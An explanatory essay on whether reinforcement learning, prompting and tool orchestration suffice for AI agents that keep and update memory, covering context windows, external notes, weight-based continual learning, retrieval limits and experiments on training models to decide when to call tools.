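# Whether Current Methods Suffice for AI Agents That Update Their Own State

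## What it means for an agent to update its own state

An AI agent is a large language model that works in a loop. It reads text, takes an action such as running a command or opening a file, sees the result, and acts again until the job is done or somebody stops it. Coding assistants are the most familiar kind. The model itself keeps nothing from one request to the next. Rijo (2026) explains in *Agent memory* that whatever looks like remembering comes from the system built around the model.

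Researchers disagree about how far that engineering can go. Some think existing methods (reinforcement learning, prompting and tool orchestration) can produce agents that decide which memory or tool to consult and when, and that revise what they carry from one task to the next. Others think this needs a new method, above all a way for the model itself to keep learning after release. But they often mean different things by an agent that "updates its own state", and the evidence is hard to weigh without separating those meanings.

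An agent's state is everything it carries forward that can change its later behaviour.

### Four places where a lesson can live

Suppose a coding agent is working on a company's app and the build, which turns source code into a running program, fails. The error message reports a missing file, but the file is there. The agent reinstalls a package, which doesn't help, then edits a path, which breaks something else. After forty minutes, it finds that the cause is a stale cache from an earlier version. It deletes the cache and the build passes. The next week, in a new session, the same error message appears. Does the agent go straight to the cache, or does it spend another forty minutes finding the cause?

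*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026), a survey of the field, describes much the same situation, in which a debugging assistant without memory retries on Monday the same fix that crashed the build on Friday. Whether the agent avoids this depends on where, if anywhere, the lesson about the cache was stored.

It starts out in the **context window**, the text a model can read at once, including instructions, conversation, open files and command output. Claude Opus 4.6, a model that the AI company Anthropic released in February 2026, can take in a million tokens (word fragments), or about 750,000 words, according to Buntz (2026), in *Claude Opus 4.6 targets research workflows with 1M-token context window*. If the error comes back an hour later in the same session, the whole episode is still in the window and the agent will probably clear the cache at once. This is in-context learning,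 a change in behaviour that comes from the text in the window while the weights stay the same. When the window fills up, many systems use compaction, which replaces the older text with a summary so that work can continue in a fresh window. Du warns that repeated compaction tends to lose rare details first, so an odd build error may be lost early. Compaction also stays within a single conversation, as SiliconANGLE (2026) points out, so it doesn't by itself carry anything over to a session that starts from scratch a week later.

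The usual answer to that is **external memory**, meaning files or databases outside the model that an agent can read and write and that outlast a session. Before finishing in week one, the agent writes a line such as "missing-file error when the file exists: clear the build cache". Anthropic's memory tool, which Rijo dates to September 2025, gives its Claude models a directory and six commands to view, create, edit, insert into, delete and rename its contents. The model requests an operation, and the developer's application carries it out. A note can affect the agent only after it is loaded back into the context window. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, loads an index of its notes at the start of every session, but only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, so the agent has to look up anything beyond that. Some systems also review and tidy the stored notes offline between sessions, which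 Anthropic calls dreaming.

The lesson could instead go into the **harness**, the program around the model that supplies its instructions, tools, memory and loop. For example, a script that clears the cache before every build would prevent the error regardless of how the model would have handled it. A developer usually makes such changes, though a coding agent with the right permissions can edit its own harness too. In practice, the harness is not always distinct from external memory. Claude Code reads instructions from ordinary text files named CLAUDE.md when it starts, so an agent that adds a line to one is both writing a note and changing its own standing instructions.

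The last part of an agent's state is its **weights**, the numbers inside the model that training sets. If a developer trained the model on the week-one session, the model might tend to check the cache even without a note in its context. This doesn't normally happen. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that a frontier model's weights are frozen after release, so telling a chatbot that it did well doesn't change them. What Claude seems to remember about a user is stored in a separate database. The article compares the model to Leonard in the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and tattoos clues on himself. One reason developers keep the weights frozen is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material overwrites old abilities.

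### The loop in symbols

Two lines capture most of this:

$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid o_t, m_t)$$

$$m_{t+1} = U(m_t, a_t)$$

Here *t* counts the steps of the loop. The observation *o_t* is the latest input, such as a user's message or the output of the failed build. The memory *m_t* is everything the agent has kept from earlier steps outside its weights, including old context, files and editable instructions. The policy π_θ is the model with weights θ. It gives a probability to every possible action, and the dot stands for all of those actions. The sign ~ means that the action *a_t* is drawn at random according to those probabilities. The update rule *U* takes the old memory and the latest action and produces the memory for the next step.

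Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, write the policy in the same way and include memory operations among the actions. The four operations are ADD(*c*), which stores content *c*; UPDATE(*idx*, *v*), which replaces the item at position *idx* with value *v*; DELETE(*idx*), which removes that item; and RETRIEVE(*q*), which searches the store with query *q*. In week one the coding agent performs an ADD. In week two, ideally, it performs a RETRIEVE with the error message as the query before doing anything else. If the team later moves the cache to another folder, someone or something has to perform an UPDATE, or the agent will follow the note to the wrong folder.

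The second equation is a simplification that works when the model does all the writing itself, because the action then contains the content of the note. Du's version also gives *U* the incoming input, the feedback from the environment and any reward, which covers a harness that logs results on its own. Du also puts a separate read function between memory and model, since the model receives only what that function fetches. *U* can append, summarise, merge duplicates, settle contradictions and delete. Du notes that one bad write can do damage for many steps afterwards, because the agent's memory and actions shape each other.

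θ has no time index, so the agent uses the same weights in both weeks. If it goes straight to the cache the second time, the cause must be a difference in *o* or *m*, or chance, since actions are sampled randomly. Nearly all current agents work this way. Their memory changes constantly, but θ stays fixed until the developer releases a new version. An agent that kept updating its weights during use would need a third equation, something like θ_(t+1) = *V*(θ_t, *m_t*, *o_t*, *a_t*), and much of the debate is over whether that equation is necessary.

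### The methods that developers already have

**Reinforcement learning** is training by trial and reward. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts θ so that the actions behind high scores become more likely. In the standard objective, which Lam and colleagues set out, the algorithm looks for the θ that makes this total as large as possible on average:

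$$R = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots + \gamma^T r_T$$

The total *R* covers one complete run, from step 0 to step *T*. The action at step *t* earns reward *r_t*, and γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) makes later rewards count for less. The average is over all the runs that the policy π_θ might produce, so training pushes θ towards whatever earns the most reward over a whole run. Often the only reward is an outcome reward, which scores the final result but not the steps along the way.

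For memory, this means that writing a note can be worthwhile even though it takes a step now, provided the run is long enough to include the later occasion when the note helps. If every training run ended with the first successful build, writing the note about the cache would take a step and never help. Developers do most of this training before release, and it can give an agent a habit (write down surprising fixes, search the notes before debugging) that carries over to errors the training never contained. The specific lesson about this cache still has to be stored in *m*.

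**Prompting** leaves θ fixed and changes the text the model reads. A developer might write in the instructions, "Search your notes before you debug, and write down any fix that surprised you." Instructions can also make a model comment on its own work. In Reflexion, a 2023 system that Lam and colleagues describe, the agent asks itself to explain why a solution failed and stores the explanation in memory for later use. Prompting is inexpensive and quick to revise. According to Du, how well it works for memory depends on how reliably the model follows instructions and how clearly those instructions describe the memory tools.

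**Tool orchestration** is how a harness and a model choose, order and combine tool calls and helper agents. The simplest form is a set of fixed rules, such as fetching the five most similar notes, summarising every twenty turns and discarding anything older than a set number of days. Du finds that such rules are predictable and easy to debug but ignore context. For example, if notes expire after five days, the cache lesson is gone before week two. More elaborate arrangements leave more of the choice to models. The Decoder's *Claude's new "Dreaming" feature is designed to let AI agents learn* describes an Anthropic service in which a lead agent hands out work to as many as 20 specialised agents, each with its own context, instructions and tools. All of them share one file system. One helper could read the build log while another went through last week's notes.

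Real systems combine all of these. For example, a developer trains a model with reinforcement learning to use tools well, describes the memory commands to it in a prompt, and builds a harness that executes the commands. Critics who say a new method is necessary mean that no such combination is enough.

### Three readings of "updates its own state"

On the weakest reading, an agent updates its own state if *it edits text that it later reads*. Current methods suffice for this if they produce an agent that chooses to write the note about the cache, without a user telling it to, and chooses to open the note when the error returns. A few clear demonstrations would be enough to show this, even if the note were wrong.

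A more demanding reading asks that the agent *measurably improve across tasks*. High scores can't establish that. Lorica (2026), in *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep*, observes that an agent can solve 95% of its tasks without getting any better at them, and recommends a comparison with an identical agent whose memory someone wipes between tasks. The difference is the gain:

gain = performance with accumulated experience − performance of the same system without it

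Performance may be measured by accuracy, but Lorica also proposes tracking cost and how often a person has to step in. For the build error, one would run week two many times with the notes and many times without them, then compare the minutes taken.

The gain can be negative. Bronsdon (2026), in *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem*, reports a test in which the facts changed and an agent that only ever added to its memory scored 0.21, against 0.31 for an agent with no memory. The first agent did update its state in the text-editing sense, but this made it perform worse. To suffice on the improvement reading, current methods must therefore deliver a positive gain that holds over many tasks, including after facts change. People differ on how large that gain has to be, usually without saying so. Someone who wants an agent that doesn't debug the same error twice is asking for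 far less than someone who wants one equivalent to an employee with six months in the job.

The strongest reading requires that *the weights change in use*. Prompting and tool orchestration can't meet this requirement because they don't change the weights. Reinforcement learning isn't ruled out, because it does. Under this reading, current methods suffice if existing training methods can run on the experience of ordinary use, after release, and leave the model better at the new work and no worse at the old. This is hard partly because ordinary use rarely comes with a score.

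Much of the dispute comes from mixing these readings. Transformer's article treats learning as essentially the updating of weights, and concludes that Claude can't really learn from its mistakes, whatever its database holds. The same article quotes Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, who expects that continued scaling of present systems will produce something indistinguishable from the way humans learn. His claim is about what the systems will be able to do, so it can be true while the weights stay frozen. An agent that saves forty minutes in week two by clearing the cache because of a note has still learned nothing in Transformer's sense.

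### Continual learners and agent memory

The standard terms don't match these readings one to one. On one common definition, an agent is a *continual learner* if it undergoes persistent updates during deployment, while people are using it. This is close to a yes-or-no test, and the update can be stored anywhere, including in a notes file. A coding agent that keeps notes therefore already passes, even if the notes are useless. The *continual learning* that people want is lasting improvement from experience during use, without loss of earlier abilities, and it is a matter of degree. This is the improvement reading with an added condition about forgetting, and it also allows the improvement to be stored in either files or weights.

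*Agent memory* is a narrower term, at least as Anthropic uses it. In Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026), it means knowledge that the model gains from experience, stores in a form it can read later, and keeps across sessions. Park (2026), in *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)*, a Korean summary of the work, explains that this excludes changes to the weights, in-context learning within one conversation, and compaction. Agent memory comes in layers. The raw transcript of week one holds all forty minutes, including the wrong turns, while a note holds the one-line rule. A wiki page might link that rule to everything else about the build, and a short text that the harness injects at the start of each session might mention that the page exists.

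AAIF's *Agent memory* counts as memory any information or execution state that persists beyond a single model call and that the agent can access later. This includes conversation history, which Anthropic excludes. An agent that clears the cache an hour after first finding the fix, in the same session, has therefore used memory by AAIF's definition and in-context learning by Anthropic's. Under either definition, an experiment on agent memory that holds θ fixed can show whether memory helps, but not what the same agent would have gained if its weights had also changed.

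## Arguments from principle about written memory and learning

If an agent's weights never change, it has to store everything it learns in text that it reads later. Researchers disagree about whether this is enough, and many of their arguments need little or no experimental data.

### A fixed model can carry out any computation

The most general argument for written memory comes from the theory of computation. A language model that reads a bounded amount of text and always gives the same output for the same input is a finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of possible states. Such a machine cannot perform the many computations that require keeping track of an unlimited amount of material. Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, showed that an existing model, Google's Flan-U-PaLM, can overcome this limit once it can read and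 write an external store. Schuurmans did not change any of the model's 540 billion weights.

In the proof, the model imitates a universal Turing machine. A Turing machine has a long tape of symbols, a head that reads one cell at a time, and a small table of rules. Given the machine's current state and the symbol under the head, a rule specifies the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. A universal machine can imitate any other Turing machine if the tape starts with the right contents. Schuurmans chose one with only 15 states and two symbols.

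The external store is a dictionary that pairs names with values. It holds the tape, the position of the head and 15 prompts, one for each state. Another entry holds the prompt to run next. In each cycle, a small program fetches that prompt, inserts the symbol under the head and sends the result to the model. The model replies with assignments, such as a new symbol for the current cell, and the program copies them into the dictionary. One assignment sets the next prompt. In state A, for example, a 0 under the head means "leave the 0, move right, go to state B", while a 1 means "leave the 1, move right, stay in A".

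Fifteen states and two symbols make 30 cases, but one state ignores the symbol, which leaves 29. Schuurmans ran all 29 prompts with the model's randomness switched off and got the correct reply each time. Since every step of the simulation is one of these cases, the whole simulation is correct however long it runs. Schuurmans also kept the surrounding program too weak to be universal by itself, so the result depends on the model. The proof requires an external store of unlimited size. A follow-up, *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024), removed the external store and used the model's own unbounded output as memory.

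In the notation of the previous section, for every procedure a computer can carry out, some memory content *m* makes the fixed policy π_θ carry it out. This includes learning procedures. Training a neural network is an algorithm, so in principle the store could hold the weights of a second network while the loop adjusted them, though extremely slowly. Frozen weights therefore do not put any computable behaviour out of reach in principle.

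But Schuurmans wrote *m* by hand, with some effort. Some models failed, the prompts had to be terse, and even Flan-U-PaLM couldn't reliably handle a conditional with an "else". The model discovered nothing about the machine it was imitating. A procedure can be expressed as long as a suitable *m* exists, but to learn it, the agent must reach such an *m* through its own updates, starting from its own experience and within a reasonable amount of time. An agent can follow a note telling it to clear the build cache, but universality has no bearing on whether it would write that note after forty minutes of wrong turns.

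### Notes, documentation and the next model

*Prosaic Continual Learning*, an online essay from early 2026, makes a more practical case. It asks how an agent could still behave as if it were learning on the job if nobody finds a good way to update weights during use. It proposes that the agent write two kinds of text after each task. Short notes, such as the language a company prefers or the folder where its documentation is, stay in the context window permanently. Longer documentation about what the agent did and found goes on disk, to consult when needed.

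The essay concedes that developers already do this and that it works only moderately well, because good notes are hard to write. The model has to work out what in its current context a fresh copy of itself would lack, then guess how that copy will react to a few words about it. The author expects this to improve as models become more capable, and sketches a way to train for it. A model finishes a task and writes notes, new copies use those notes on further tasks, and the reward depends on performance across all the tasks, minus a penalty for the notes' length. Most of the further tasks would be similar to the original, but about a tenth would be unrelated, to teach the model when to ignore its notes. The author had not tested the scheme.

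The author argues that an agent's notes only need to fit in its context window until a better model is released. Suppose the window holds a million tokens, half of it reserved for the current task. An agent that does ten tasks a day and adds 1,000 tokens of permanent notes per task would fill the other half in 50 days. The author assumes that by then the developer will have released a better model, which can inherit the notes, compress them and continue the work. These numbers are made up, and the author considers them pessimistic because most notes could just point to documentation. At 1,000 tokens a day in total, the space would last 500 days. The agent's general intelligence would improve only when a new model arrives, but the author points out that adult humans don't become much more intelligent on the job either.

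On this view, people have to consolidate what they learn because they can hold only about ten things in mind at once, so a system that can hold a million tokens might not need to. The suggestion is interesting but not yet much of an argument, because a model that can fit text into its context window may not use it well. One commenter who works with language models daily replied that the models' attention is in many ways worse than a person's.

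Another commenter raised a more fundamental objection. A new model is better in general, but its developer hasn't trained it on what happened in this particular office. If the old agent failed to pick up a skill from its context, the new one inherits only the notes about that failure. In the commenter's example, a model can learn the rules of chess from text in its context window, but there is no sign that it could match the best human players by learning from the same amount of material. The author replied that Claude can play a made-up game after reading the rules and some examples, and that if it recorded its mistakes and the reasons for them, the next copy would play better. Both could be right, because the reply makes *some* improvement plausible, which is what a positive gain requires, while the objection concerns mastery.

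### Patel and the saxophone

Dwarkesh Patel made the best-known case against written memory in a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast. A child learns the saxophone by blowing into it, listening and adjusting. Patel asks the reader to imagine instead a teacher who sends each student away after the first mistake and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads these instructions and tries to play Charlie Parker without any practice. Nobody would learn the saxophone this way, however good the instructions became. Patel thinks users of language models are in this teacher's position, because they can teach a model only by rewriting its prompt.

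Patel had spent over a hundred hours building language-model tools for the podcast. They tidied transcripts and picked clips passably, but they didn't improve the way a human editor does, by noticing small things about the audience and the host over many months. Summaries didn't solve this. Even Claude Code would sometimes undo an optimisation that it and Patel had worked out together, because compaction had removed the reason for it. Patel expected this to be worse outside software, where less of the work exists as text.

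The saxophone analogy is strongest for skills that the model lacks entirely. Each new student in the story starts out unable to play, whereas the model starts each session already able to program, write and edit. One sentence is enough to transfer the whole lesson about the stale cache. An editor's sense of when a conversation drags lies somewhere between these cases, as Patel's own experience shows. While co-writing an essay, Patel found the model's suggestions bad for about four paragraphs, rewrote them, and then began to get good ones. So the model could pick up something about Patel's taste from examples in its context window, but lost it when the session ended. The essay doesn't consider keeping the rewritten paragraphs themselves instead of a summary, which might preserve more of what the model picked up.

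In February 2026, Patel put the objection to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on the Dwarkesh Podcast. Amodei said that users of coding agents seldom complain that the model doesn't know their codebase. Patel suggested that code is a special case because the codebase serves as an external memory, which other jobs may lack. Amodei replied that this example supports his view, since a new programmer may need six months to understand a codebase, while a model just reads it into context. He later compared in-context learning to human learning on the job, "but a little weaker and a little short term", and estimated that a million tokens can amount to days of human learning. Patel's point about code seems right, and it narrows the disagreement a good deal. Written memory should work best in jobs where the important knowledge is already written down or easily could be.

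Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to the essay by defending reinforcement learning, which Patel had dismissed as too laborious because somebody would have to build a practice environment for every small part of an editor's job. Greenblatt thinks people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, and that reinforcement learning could do the same using outside feedback and the model's own judgement of its results. At the time, models judged their own work less reliably than people did and learned less from each example, but Greenblatt called these differences of degree. If he is right, no new method is necessary, but his proposal changes the weights, so it doesn't support the claim that written memory is enough.

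### Storing experience and learning from it

Henning (2025), in *Continual Learning*, separates two abilities that are easy to run together. A system with long-term memory can store facts and retrieve them. A continual learner also has to learn from what it stores, by refining its internal representations, generalising across tasks and adapting as the world changes. A home robot that can't remember which plants it watered last week lacks the storage. One that keeps a perfect watering log, and goes on drowning the cactus, has storage without learning. (The cactus is an added illustration.)

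Henning also wrote that current models had no structured control over external memory, which was already too strong a claim for an agent using Anthropic's memory tool. The distinction between written memory and learning still holds, because an agent can keep an accurate record of a hundred failed builds without being any quicker at the next one.

The distinction doesn't establish that learning has to happen in the weights. *Agentic Memory Management Is the Next Frontier of Information Retrieval* (2026) divides an agent's memory into constants, functions and operators, and describes learning as "lifting" material from one level to the next. Constants are episodes and facts. An agent can generalise similar episodes into a reusable procedure, which is a function. If the same correction keeps recurring across several procedures, the agent can turn it into an operator that modifies them all. The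 paper's example is a travel assistant whose user repeatedly rejects overnight options.

For the coding agent, "clearing the cache fixed Tuesday's build" is a constant. A short routine for any missing-file error where the file exists is a function. A rule such as "in every debugging routine, try steps you can undo before you edit anything" acts as an operator. All three are text, but only the first just records what happened. So written memory can hold the results of generalisation, though someone still has to show that models generalise the right things. At least some of this counts as learning on every reading except the strongest, which requires the weights to change.

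### Experts who consolidate and novices who look things up

Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026), in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, base their case on research into human expertise. In a 1981 experiment by Chi and colleagues, physics novices sorted problems by surface features, such as whether they included an inclined plane, while experts sorted them by principles such as conservation of energy. Experts have stored more cases, but they also represent the subject differently. According to the theory that Xu and colleagues rely on, the brain develops this expertise as memories of episodes gradually reshape slower and more permanent networks, partly during sleep. They call an agent with fixed weights a "frozen novice" because it never makes that transition and starts each session with more notes but the same novice understanding.

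They add a theorem. Suppose a field has *k* concepts, and the agent must answer questions that combine two of them. There are *N* = *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs. The agent has stored correct answers for *n* pairs and gets all of those right. On the remaining pairs, it has to work out the combination from the examples it retrieves, and its accuracy there is at most ᾱ. Its overall accuracy then satisfies

$$\text{accuracy} \le \frac{n}{N} + \left(1 - \frac{n}{N}\right)\bar{\alpha}$$

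One hundred concepts form 4,950 pairs. If ᾱ is 0.6 and the target is 90% accuracy, the agent must store at least three quarters of the pairs, or about 3,713. With 200 concepts the requirement rises to 14,925, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of *k*. The number of examples that a suitable learner needs when it updates its weights depends on how complicated the combining rule is, and may be far smaller.

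The argument depends on ᾱ. If the model infers the combining rule from a few examples or reads it in a note, ᾱ can reach 0.9, and the theorem no longer separates the two systems. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this. They expect ᾱ to stay low in specialised areas that training barely covered, such as new clinical protocols or one company's legal conventions, but they treat it as something to measure. They also acknowledge that nobody has yet shown reliable weight updating at the scale of leading models, so the weight-updating learner in their comparison is partly hypothetical.

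One reply to the frozen-novice argument is that text can be consolidated too. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) describes systems that merge related fragments of an agent's memory into higher-level insights, or replace a whole cluster with one representative summary. Xu and colleagues answer that this improves the notes but not the model reading them, and that the competence disappears without the notes. The second point is true by definition of any agent with fixed weights, but it matters little in practice unless the agent fails to retrieve a relevant note.

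Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, makes a version of the argument that doesn't rest on the analogy with people. In the discussion of *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, from March 2026, he grants that a model can do anything through its context window in a trivial sense, by emulating a Turing machine without understanding it. As a more realistic case, he considers a model trained on text with all traces of linear algebra removed, then given linear algebra textbooks in its context window. He predicts that it couldn't answer tricky questions that go beyond the books.

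His reason is that a model produces each token by passing the text through a fixed number of layers once. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices, and Byrnes doubts that there are enough layers to build up the whole chain in one pass. The model can write down intermediate thoughts, but at the next token it processes both the textbook and those thoughts with the same unchanged weights. A student's brain would change over weeks of study, and she could learn the material without writing her thoughts down.

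A commenter replied that writing does break the chain into stages. Once the model has worked out what a matrix is, it can write an explanation that its early layers can process quickly, which leaves the later layers free for the next concept. The commenter added that reinforcement learning could reward models for writing such explanations. Byrnes answered that textbooks already contain good explanations, so the model's own text only makes the textbook longer. The commenter agreed that models of the time would fail the linear algebra test, but did not agree that later models must fail it too.

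Neither of them had experimental evidence. The universality results show that a fixed model can carry out arbitrarily long chains of steps by reading its own output, so the number of layers can't be an absolute barrier. It is still unclear whether a passage of text can make an unfamiliar idea usable within a single pass, and answering that probably requires an experiment. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* likewise suggests that weight-based learning could form abstractions that didn't exist in the model before. These questions matter more for original science than for most office work. A coding agent, for example, can understand a note about a stale cache without needing a new concept.

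### A year of notes in numbers

Even if an agent can put every lesson into words, it has to find the right ones later. Suppose it writes 5,000 tokens of lessons each working day. After 250 days it has 1.25 million tokens, more than a million-token window can hold even with no task in it. If the agent reserves half the window for work, as in *Prosaic Continual Learning*, its notes fill the other half after 100 days. From then on, it must compress them or search them.

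Suppose a search finds any particular lesson with probability 0.8. If a task needs five lessons, the search will find all of them only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

| Chance of finding each lesson | Two needed | Five needed | Ten needed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

The calculation assumes that the searches succeed or fail independently, that the task fails if even one lesson is missing, and that the agent searches only once. It also assumes that the agent recorded each lesson correctly and will apply it once found. The answer depends heavily on these assumptions. If the five lessons are always found or missed together, the probability of finding all five is 0.8. If the agent notices that something is missing and gets an independent second try at each lesson, its chance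 of finding each one rises to 0.96, and its chance of finding all five rises to about 0.82. Merging the five lessons into one page about the build also helps, because the agent then has only one thing to find, provided the merged page keeps the details that matter.

A better index raises the 0.8 directly, but one common kind has limits. Many search systems turn each note into an embedding, a list of numbers of fixed length, and return the notes whose embeddings best match the query's. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) shows that the length of the list restricts which sets of documents any query can return together. Some combinations of five lessons may therefore never come up in one search. Leading embedding models failed a test that Weller and colleagues built from very simple queries, so the limit isn't confined to contrived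 cases. Longer embeddings help, and *Scaling Laws for Embedding Dimension in Information Retrieval* (2026) derives formulas that predict retrieval performance from embedding length and model size. An agent can also avoid the problem by running five separate searches, or by searching for exact words such as the text of an error message.

A longer context window postpones the need to search notes. At 5,000 tokens a day, ten million tokens would hold 2,000 working days of notes. Amodei told Patel that longer windows are an engineering problem of training at greater lengths and finding the memory to serve them. But a model can overlook a lesson that is in its window. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 brings one million token context window* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% at a million tokens on MRCR v2, a test of finding information hidden in long texts, against 18.5% for the earlier Sonnet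 4.5. Anthropic's *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6* gives the Opus score as 78.3%, close to the illustrative 0.8.

If one treats those scores loosely as the chance of finding a single lesson, the chance of finding five rises from about 1 in 4,600 for Sonnet 4.5 to about 1 in 4 for Opus 4.6. A conclusion about written memory drawn from the older model would have been badly out of date within months. A model trained on a lesson doesn't have to search for it, but may still fail to recall it. These arguments don't give the probability of that failure, so the arithmetic doesn't automatically favour storing lessons in weights.

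### What argument alone can't settle

Most of these disputes depend on quantities that nobody can determine by reasoning alone. They include ᾱ for a given field, the chance that an agent finds and uses a lesson it has stored, and how much of a job's know-how anyone can write down. The last probably varies enormously between debugging a build and editing a podcast, so written memory may be enough for one job but not another.

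Xu and colleagues propose a test of the disagreement between the two sides. An agent works in some field for many sessions and encounters each concept only in isolation. It then answers questions that combine the concepts in new ways. The test would compare four versions of the agent built on the same model, with the same experience and the same amount of computing. One retrieves past episodes, one retrieves summarised rules, one updates its weights, and one both retrieves and updates. If an agent with fixed weights kept matching the ones that update, Xu and colleagues would accept that their claim about performance is false in that field. They have not run this comparison on a leading model.

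## Training experiments on when to call a tool

A note about the build cache helps only if the agent opens it. Opening a note is a tool call, like searching the web or using a calculator, so experiments on tool use are relevant to whether existing methods can produce an agent that decides when to consult its memory.

In older systems, the harness determines when to call a tool. With standard retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches a document collection using the user's question and pastes the top results into the context window before running the model. It does this for every question, even one the model could answer without a search, such as what the capital of France is. Since 2022, researchers have had the model make this choice, first through prompts and then through training.

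### From scripts to prompts to training

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) kept the weights of Google's PaLM-540B fixed and showed it a few worked examples in which a person alternated thoughts with actions. The actions were searching for a Wikipedia page, looking up a phrase in it, and finishing with an answer. The model then chose its own searches, with mixed results. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two or more articles, it answered 27.4% correctly, compared with 29.4% when it reasoned without tools.

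A combination of the two reached 35.1%, but part of the choice between them still depended on a hand-written rule. If the searching agent had no answer after seven steps, the harness stopped the search and took a majority vote over 21 answers from the model's own knowledge. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) later attributed ReAct's success in a text-based game to the close resemblance between the examples in the prompt and the task.

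Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, trained the choice into the weights of GPT-J, a model with 6.7 billion parameters. The model went through ordinary web text and proposed calls to tools such as a calculator or a search engine. A program ran each call, and kept it only if

$$L_{\text{without}} - L_{\text{with}} \ge \tau$$

Here *L* is the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the words that follow, and τ is a threshold. In the sentence "Out of 1400 participants, 400 (or 29%) passed the test", a calculator result of 0.29 just before "29%" makes that number easy to predict, so the call stays. Schick and colleagues then trained the model on the text with the remaining calls inserted. Its score on ASDiv, a set of maths word problems, rose from 7.5 to 40.4.

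The model also became somewhat selective. On a test of factual knowledge, it called a tool for 40% of the items. It got 44% of the other items right without a tool, compared with 35% of all items when it had no tools, so it tended to skip calls on items it was more likely to get right alone. When Schick and colleagues made calls easier to trigger, the overall score rose but this selectivity disappeared. Toolformer also couldn't feed one tool's output into another, and it didn't account for how much computation a call takes.

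### How Search-R1 learns to search

Reinforcement learning, which the survey *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (2026) treats as a paradigm of its own, lets a model practise whole sequences of calls. Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) applied it in *Search-R1* to Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The prompt tells the model to reason first and, if it finds that it lacks some knowledge, to search as often as it likes. When the model writes a query between two special markers, the harness pauses it, searches a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and adds three passages to its context window. The model can then reason about them, search again or answer. For example, to find out where a film's director was born, it could search for the film, read the director's name and then search for the director.

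The model receives only an outcome reward, which is 1 if its final answer exactly matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise, so it gets no credit for searching or for writing a good query.

One complication is that each run mixes text from the model with text from Wikipedia. Leaving out the terms that keep each update small, the training objective is

$$J = \frac{1}{\sum_t I_t}\sum_t I_t\,\rho_t A_t$$

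The index *t* runs over the tokens. The advantage *A_t* measures how much better the run turned out than the algorithm predicted, and ρ_t is the token's probability under the new weights divided by its probability under the old ones. The mask *I_t* is 1 for tokens the model wrote and 0 for retrieved tokens, which the model still reads. Without the mask, a right answer would also train the model to produce the retrieved Wikipedia passages. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the average score over seven question sets was 0.431 with the mask and 0.343 without it. *R1-Searcher* (2025) uses the same mask on the grounds that the model isn't supposed to generate the documents, and *R-Search* (2025) adds that including them puts noise into the updates.

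| Average score on seven question sets | 7 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---:|---:|
| Prompted to search while reasoning (Search-o1) | 0.206 | 0.255 |
| Reinforcement learning without search | 0.276 | 0.229 |
| One scripted search (RAG) | 0.304 | 0.270 |
| Search-R1, better variant | 0.431 | 0.325 |

Jin and colleagues trained on only two of the seven sets, and the larger model also beat RAG on each of the other five. This is good evidence that an outcome reward is enough to teach a model to run its own searches, and that the behavior carries over to new questions. It is weaker evidence that the model learned *when* to search, because the gain also reflects better queries and better use of the results, and the reward did not penalize extra searches. The number of searches rose during training, as one would expect without a penalty.

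### When a call is worth its cost

Suppose a right answer is worth 1, a tool call costs 0.1, and the call raises the chance of success from 0.6 to 0.9. Calling is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 on average and not calling is worth 0.6, so the agent should call. If the model alone would succeed 0.85 of the time, it should answer directly, because 0.85 is more than 0.8. Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, derive the general rule, which for a single call is

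$$p_{\text{tool}} - p_{\text{alone}} > \frac{c}{R}$$

where *c* is the cost of the call and *R* is the value of a right answer. Calling when the left side is smaller is overuse, and not calling when it is larger is underuse. An outcome reward sets *c* to zero, so an improvement of one in ten thousand is enough to justify a call. The model also has to act on its own estimate of *p*_alone. If it underrates itself, it will call too often even with the right price. And *p*_alone differs from model to model, whereas most earlier work, according to *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026), labelled each question once as needing a tool or not.

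The same rule applies to memory. If searching its notes takes the coding agent a minute, and a stored fix would save it forty, searching saves time on average whenever the chance of finding the fix is above 1 in 40. Failing to search when the notes contain the fix therefore wastes far more time than searching when they don't.

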